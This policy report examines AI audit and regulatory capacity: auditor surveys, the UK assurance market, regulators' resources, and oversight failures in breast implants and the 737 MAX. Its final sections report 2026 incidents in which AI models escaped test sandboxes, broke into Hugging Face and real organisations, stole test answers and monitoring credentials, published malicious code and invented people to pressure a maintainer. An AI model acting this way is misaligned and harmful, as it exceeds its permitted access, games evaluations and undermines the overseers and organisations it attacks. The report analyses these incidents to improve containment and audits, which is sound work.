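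Auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two main obstacles. Some interviewees said that company lawyers preferred not to know about discrimination, because knowing could create liability. Of 43 auditors, 28 (65%) said clients would not commit to fixing problems found in audits. Even if those 43 had been a random sample, the share among all auditors could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

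Access depended on who employed the auditor. No internal auditor reported lacking the necessary access, but 58% of outside auditors hired by the company did, as did half of the auditors who had no contract with it. The survey included only 11 auditors in the last group, so half is about five people.

### Later studies of auditors

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, mostly in North America, and catalogues 390 auditing tools up to September 2023. Nearly half of the tools helped set or manage standards, often through statements of principle or checklists. Only about a dozen gave outsiders controlled access to a company's models or data, and two helped auditors communicate their results.

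Auditors complained that the many documents about standards were vague or dealt only with fairness. One asked, "What are we auditing for?" Another wanted "something to force people to give me their data" and said that companies usually let in people willing to be nice about the technology. Companies could also ask auditors to explain their purpose before granting access, which gave the companies a chance to prepare.

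Not everyone wanted inside access. A journalist who audits algorithms called it a possible "trap", because a visitor sees only part of what goes on, and preferred to analyse a system's outputs. This makes sense for a public website, where anyone can collect thousands of outputs, but it would not reveal what an AI developer does with a model it hasn't released.

The experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) were more closely involved in today's evaluations of large models. Three of them said that people judge evaluators mainly by informal impressions of their work and reputation. Four said evaluators would welcome agreed time limits for audits, since companies rush to release their products. They also thought that auditors used evaluation reports more than policymakers did, partly because the reports assume technical readers, which would probably make them difficult for a hospital manager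 too.

These studies are not fully independent of each other. Raji worked on both the 2022 survey and the study of tools, and the tools study recruited people through its researchers' professional networks, so some of the same auditors may have taken part in both. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, but cites these two studies in support. The New York bias auditors who struggled to get data from software vendors are a somewhat more independent source, because researchers recruited them for work on one law.

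Larger surveys have low response rates. For *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), researchers invited 1,720 people with relevant experience, whom they found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and received 143 responses, or about 8%, before screening. People who answer a long questionnaire about auditing are probably the ones who care most about it, so their views may differ from those of people who didn't reply. For example, if 90% of those who replied favoured a requirement but only half of the others did, support among everyone invited would be about 53%.

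### The size of the assurance market

The newest official figures for the British AI assurance market are for 2024. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* puts the market's gross value added, roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services, at £1.01 billion. BCS, the professional body for computing, reports that the 524 firms employ about 12,572 people in AI assurance, and that the 84 specialised firms account for about £360 million of the total.

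The figure of 12,572 people covers AI assurance goods and services of every kind, so not all of them are auditors, let alone people who could test a frontier model. Whittaker reports in *AI assurance* that the number of specialised firms had risen from 17 in an earlier count. The industry has clearly grown, but some of that increase could come from a more thorough search.

Two forecasts of the size of the UK's AI assurance market differ widely, and neither covers the quality of audits. The government says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to growth come down. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that prepared the government's estimate, gives £6.53 billion in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* if growth continues at its recent rate. The lower figure requires the market to grow by about 18.5% a year for 11 years, and the higher one by about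 30%.

Frontier Economics interviewed people in the market, who thought that supply lagged behind potential demand and that both were lower than they could be. One reason is that buyers can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one, so careful auditors struggle to charge more. Another is that some of the benefits of an audit go to people who don't pay for it, such as a hospital's patients. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, also found limits on both supply and demand.

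techUK, the technology industry's trade body, said in 2026 that Britain was short of professionals who combine technical, legal, ethical and sector-specific skills. They have no agreed skills framework, clear career path or professional body. techUK represents assurance firms as well as their customers and will lead the industry advisory group of the government's assurance consortium. It therefore has an interest in the market growing, but it would be odd for it to invent a shortage that makes its own members look unprepared.

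### What British regulators say they lack

Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work includes AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, published *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, based on interviews with regulators. They reported gaps in skills, coordination, leadership and money. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, wrote in its summary that large and small regulators had similar problems. The most prominent was limited "absorptive capacity", an organisation's ability to take in new knowledge and use it. A regulator with this problem could hire AI specialists and still not change how it inspects.

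UKTIN's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* describes a February 2024 government package, including £10 million, meant to give regulators the skills and tools to deal with AI. Split evenly among 13 regulators, that £10 million would be about £770,000 each, enough for a small team for a year or two.

Two years later, three regulators gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, recorded in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Their resources were very unequal. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said it had around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning, and called the pace of change a challenge it was "resourced to meet". The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described as a 35% cut. It expected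 only a small cost-of-living increase for the coming year.

This is partly because Ofcom charges fees to the companies it regulates, whereas the EHRC depends on a government grant. When the government introduced its five AI principles, the EHRC received no extra money to apply them and said it had no plans to write dedicated guidance, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*.

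Regulators have mixed motives when they answer questions about their resources, because they want more money from Parliament but don't want to admit that they can't do their jobs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, said it could "always use more to do more". Ofcom's figure of 60 experts is more useful evidence because someone could check it, but it doesn't show how many of them could test a frontier model.

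### Whether regulators need more powers

The ICO told the committee that it had enough legal power to act on harms involving personal data. It is also gaining powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Ofcom was less sure about its reach, because some AI chatbots and image generators aren't clearly covered by the online safety law. Both the ICO and the EHRC said they could not veto a new AI product.

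The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, require independent checks of safety claims, or halt a release. This is compatible with the ICO's answer, because a regulator can have all the powers it needs for data protection even if nobody can stop an unsafe model.

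In finance, a parliamentary committee was more worried that regulators were not using their powers. BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in January the committee found the government, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about AI risks. According to the law firm HFW, the committee wanted the regulators to publish guidance and run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical suppliers, which a 2023 law already allows.

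In its final report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new AI regulator, whereas the regulators at the February hearing had favoured better funding and coordination of existing bodies. The regulators know their work well, but they might also lose some of it to a new regulator. The committee relied on over 70 written submissions and ten sessions with witnesses, and people who write to a human rights committee about AI are probably more worried about it than most. An inquiry like this can identify gaps in the law, but it can't measure how common a problem is.

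National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* says that in a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 130 financial regulators worldwide, 40% were still exploring how to use AI themselves and 2% had reached the most advanced stage. Among financial firms, 40% were in one of the two most advanced stages. This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because a regulator might supervise banks' models well without using AI in its own office.

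### Staff in the United States and the EU

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a 2025 source on "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States. Uncompetitive pay makes it hard for agencies to hire and keep specialists. In March 2025, the US health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would not affect device reviewers or inspectors, but reviewers also rely on colleagues in other jobs. The total also doesn't show how many AI specialists left. New York City's consumer protection agency, by contrast, has gained money and staff this year.

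The European Commission's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The 125 include lawyers, economists and operations staff, and the office's six units, one of which is called "AI for Societal Good", do more than enforcement. Under one proposal, the safety unit alone would have 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act would have 200.

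Member states were still deciding how many staff their own authorities would have. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that these authorities must combine technical knowledge with expertise in regulation and fundamental rights, and that running sandboxes for financial technology has already taken a lot of staff time. Both papers analyse what the law demands of the authorities but don't survey the officials, who might report different problems.

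### Competition for the same experts

Auditors mostly say they lack clear criteria, access to data, and clients who will act on their findings, while regulators more often mention a lack of money, skills and coordination. A law could give auditors access to data without increasing the number of trained experts, and a bigger budget would do little for a regulator that has no authority over the developer.

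Auditors and regulators both need people who can test AI models, and they have to compete with AI companies for them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. It warns of a "monoculture" in which auditors and developers share friends and ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for evaluation organisations, so they know the field from the inside and could benefit from more investment in it.

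The EHRC's annual budget equals roughly three weeks of what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on embedded evaluation, so it can hardly outbid them for experts. If all 13 British regulators wanted as many AI experts as Ofcom has, they would need about 780 in total. A shared team that tested the main models once for everyone would need far fewer, though each regulator would still need some people who understood the results. The EU has a similar problem because, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out, Brussels and the member states are recruiting at the same time.

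Relying on auditors can reduce the number of experts a regulator needs if the regulator repeats only a sample of the auditors' tests. In a 2026 survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues, respondents rated a mix of independent verification and other oversight at least as highly as verification alone for catching real harms. They also considered technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification. A mixed system needs that expertise for both the verification and the other oversight.

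Compulsory audits would at first worsen the competition for experienced evaluators. The auditors in the 2022 survey complained about a lack of willing clients, which a law can fix quickly. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. They add that California passed a law in September 2026 to designate verification organisations, though it doesn't require developers to use them. More people will train as auditors if the work is steady, but they will need longer to become experienced evaluators than a legislature needs to require audits.

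Surveys can't show how severe the shortage of experts is, because respondents can say they need more without having to prove it. Better evidence would be how many posts stay vacant, how long they take to fill, and how many applicants can find a fault deliberately placed in a model. An outside review can also show that a regulator isn't using the help it has, as the State Comptroller's review of the enforcement of New York City's law on automated hiring tools did.

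## Case reports of failed oversight in aviation, medical implants and AI

Inquiries and court cases after a disaster sometimes establish that oversight missed something important, which auditors and regulators rarely admit in surveys. Such cases can show which check failed and who had the power to do better, but they don't cover faults that inspectors caught in time, because those don't lead to inquiries.

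### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that had passed the checks EU law required. Taylor Wessing (2017) notes that PIP itself commissioned the notified body, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland. According to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017), it emerged in 2010 that PIP had been filling implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone.

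TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's design documents and its quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the design. It announced its factory visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The law did not generally require TÜV Rheinland to visit unannounced, test implants or read PIP's invoices. Reading them would have been the cheapest check, since a factory that sells more implants than it could fill with the approved silicone it bought must be using silicone from another source. Compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-3 audits, applies the same idea to an AI developer's chips.

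The French sector regulator found the unapproved silicone when it inspected PIP's factory in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants had increased. PIP had been cheating for most of a decade by then, so the case offers little support for sector regulators either.

Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable to patients. The law firm CMS (2017) reports that a German court found in 2013 that the company had not violated its duty of care. Also in 2013, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a court in Toulon held the company liable to French patients whether or not PIP had deceived it.

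In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies are there to protect the people who end up with the device, but left national courts to decide whether those people can claim compensation (Palmer and Campbell, 2017). The court also held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records, but must take all the necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may break the rules. Schmitt, the German patient, lost her claim that June, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. If a law on AI audits left liability this vague, people harmed by the same model could wait just as long and get equally contradictory answers.

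The PIP scandal heavily influenced the revision of the EU's device laws, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). Under the rules in force since 2021, notified bodies that approve a manufacturer's quality system must visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. This is a big improvement for implants, but an AI developer could replace its models many times between visits.

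The case is strong evidence that checking a company's procedures is no substitute for testing its product when the company is lying.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two 737 MAX planes later crashed, killing 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

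The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to a unit that the manufacturer sets up from its own employees. At Boeing, these employees are supposed to represent the FAA when they check designs, but the company pays them and controls their careers. The FAA decides which checks to keep for itself based largely on how dangerous a failure would be.

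The manufacturer's own danger rating therefore affects how closely the FAA examines a system. According to House investigators quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down how new it was, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and an international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA had received only fragmented information about it.

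The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report in September 2020. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the verdict, which blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and called the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA.

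Some of the FAA's own experts saw problems, but the agency sometimes overruled them, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the FAA's head at the time, Stephen Dickson, rejected the idea that the certification system was broken. The wider record partly supports him. No US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, and the FAA delegated work throughout. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, so this record doesn't settle whether delegation is safe. But delegation has usually been far less dangerous than the 737 MAX case alone would suggest.

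In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts for the agency, penalises managers who put pressure on those employees, and makes manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA still delegates certification work to these employees. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX because bolts were missing, and accident investigators later criticised both Boeing and the FAA's oversight. The certification reforms were not aimed at this fault, which arose in manufacturing rather than design.

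The aviation regulator, one of the most experienced sector regulators in the world, depended on the company's experts to learn what was dangerous. A medicines agency or a banking supervisor would depend even more on an AI developer's experts. The exceptions to external evaluation in the EU's Code of Practice have a similar weakness, because the developer is the first to judge whether they apply.

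### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well two models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and stole them from its database.

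The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the attack involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it. OpenAI says its own staff also found the unusual activity, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

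OpenAI also had warnings, which it described in a technical report in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for exploiting their environment, which may have taught them to do so.

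The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the developer logs that some auditors rely on. METR argued in October that companies should treat these monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so their work mostly did not cover the warnings in May and June. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and would want investigators to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. OpenAI has deactivated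 and encrypted the more capable of the two models, which is a sensible precaution but means nobody can rerun it without OpenAI's help.

Arnold and Llerena, two policy experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can demand evidence.

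### Three break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April, about three months earlier. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

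Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside evaluation company that supplied the test environment, left the environment connected to the internet, so the models could reach real systems without having to escape. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued after identifying the system as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

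Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That view is fair for the open connection but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which kept going. Anthropic adds that its newest model behaved best, but rightly warns against concluding much from three different situations.

An auditor who read a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000. Trying to open a website from inside the test environment before the first run could have revealed the internet connection in minutes.

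### A test by the UK government

On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, in 19 ways. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

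Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5 (about 21% of its 43 runs), and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to other situations because some tasks were set up incorrectly, which led the agent to believe there was no permitted way to solve them. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used.

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, as was common in such tests. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran and was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

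It is still unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real. In UK AISI's later replay of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

The institute is among the most capable testers outside the AI companies, and Irregular builds such tests professionally. Compulsory audits could therefore cause more of these incidents unless the containment rules also cover auditors' own test environments.

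### Which authorities could act

No sector regulator had obvious authority over these tests, because a model attacking a software company from inside a laboratory did not clearly fall under the rules for medical devices, vehicles or banking. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices across the economy, investigated instead. Its investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that on 14 October the agency sent both companies demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. It also planned to make executives testify. The FTC's powers cover unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. They fit these incidents awkwardly because the known victims were mostly other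 organisations rather than the AI companies' customers.

Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI, and IAPP reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions for a planned Senate investigation. The White House accord followed in late September. In October, after a further disclosure by Anthropic, the president's AI task force announced that companies must report incidents immediately and fix the causes.

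The European Commission has a law for developers of general-purpose models, but it may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, using powers it had held only since 2 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. They included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

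The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, and lawyers doubt that the Commission can get around this. But people familiar with the matter argue that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

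The exemption makes sense for a student training a small model, but it also covers frontier developers, who do some of their most dangerous testing before release, with safeguards off. Sector laws also apply mostly to products on the market, so moving oversight from a general law to sector regulators wouldn't close this gap. A legislature would have to explicitly cover developers' internal testing in the law.

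### What an audit might have caught

Anthropic had a certified AI management system when its models broke into the three organisations, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify how to isolate a hacking test. More specific audit items might have helped.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models exploited an unknown flaw | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
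| Who noticed | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff | Anthropic, searching old records | The institute's security team |
| Delay | At least a week before OpenAI knew its models were responsible | About three months for the earliest case | Up to three days |
| Most useful audit item | Tracing past alerts to see what staff did about them | Trying to get online from inside the test | Checking for live monitoring that can stop a run |

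An audit under the accord might have missed the failure at OpenAI. The auditor checks whether monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and OpenAI's monitoring tool did raise an alert in June. The mistake was the decision to let the test continue. To find that mistake, an auditor would have had to pick some past alerts and ask who saw each one, what they decided and why.

About six weeks passed between the first warning in late May and the escape in early July. A yearly audit on a random date would have had about a 12% chance of falling in that period, and the auditor would still have had to find the warning and persuade OpenAI to act on it.

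Outsiders had reported the general problem about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 drew on confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. METR had no power to require changes, unlike the PCAOB, which can penalise the firms it inspects. No AI auditor had such power, so nobody can know whether one would have prevented the attack.

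The number of similar incidents is also unknown. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may be trivial. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out useful material such as an agent's reasoning. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during tests. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have contained its models well, or may never have searched its records. If every developer had to search its records as Anthropic did and publish how many runs it had checked, outsiders could begin to distinguish between these two cases.
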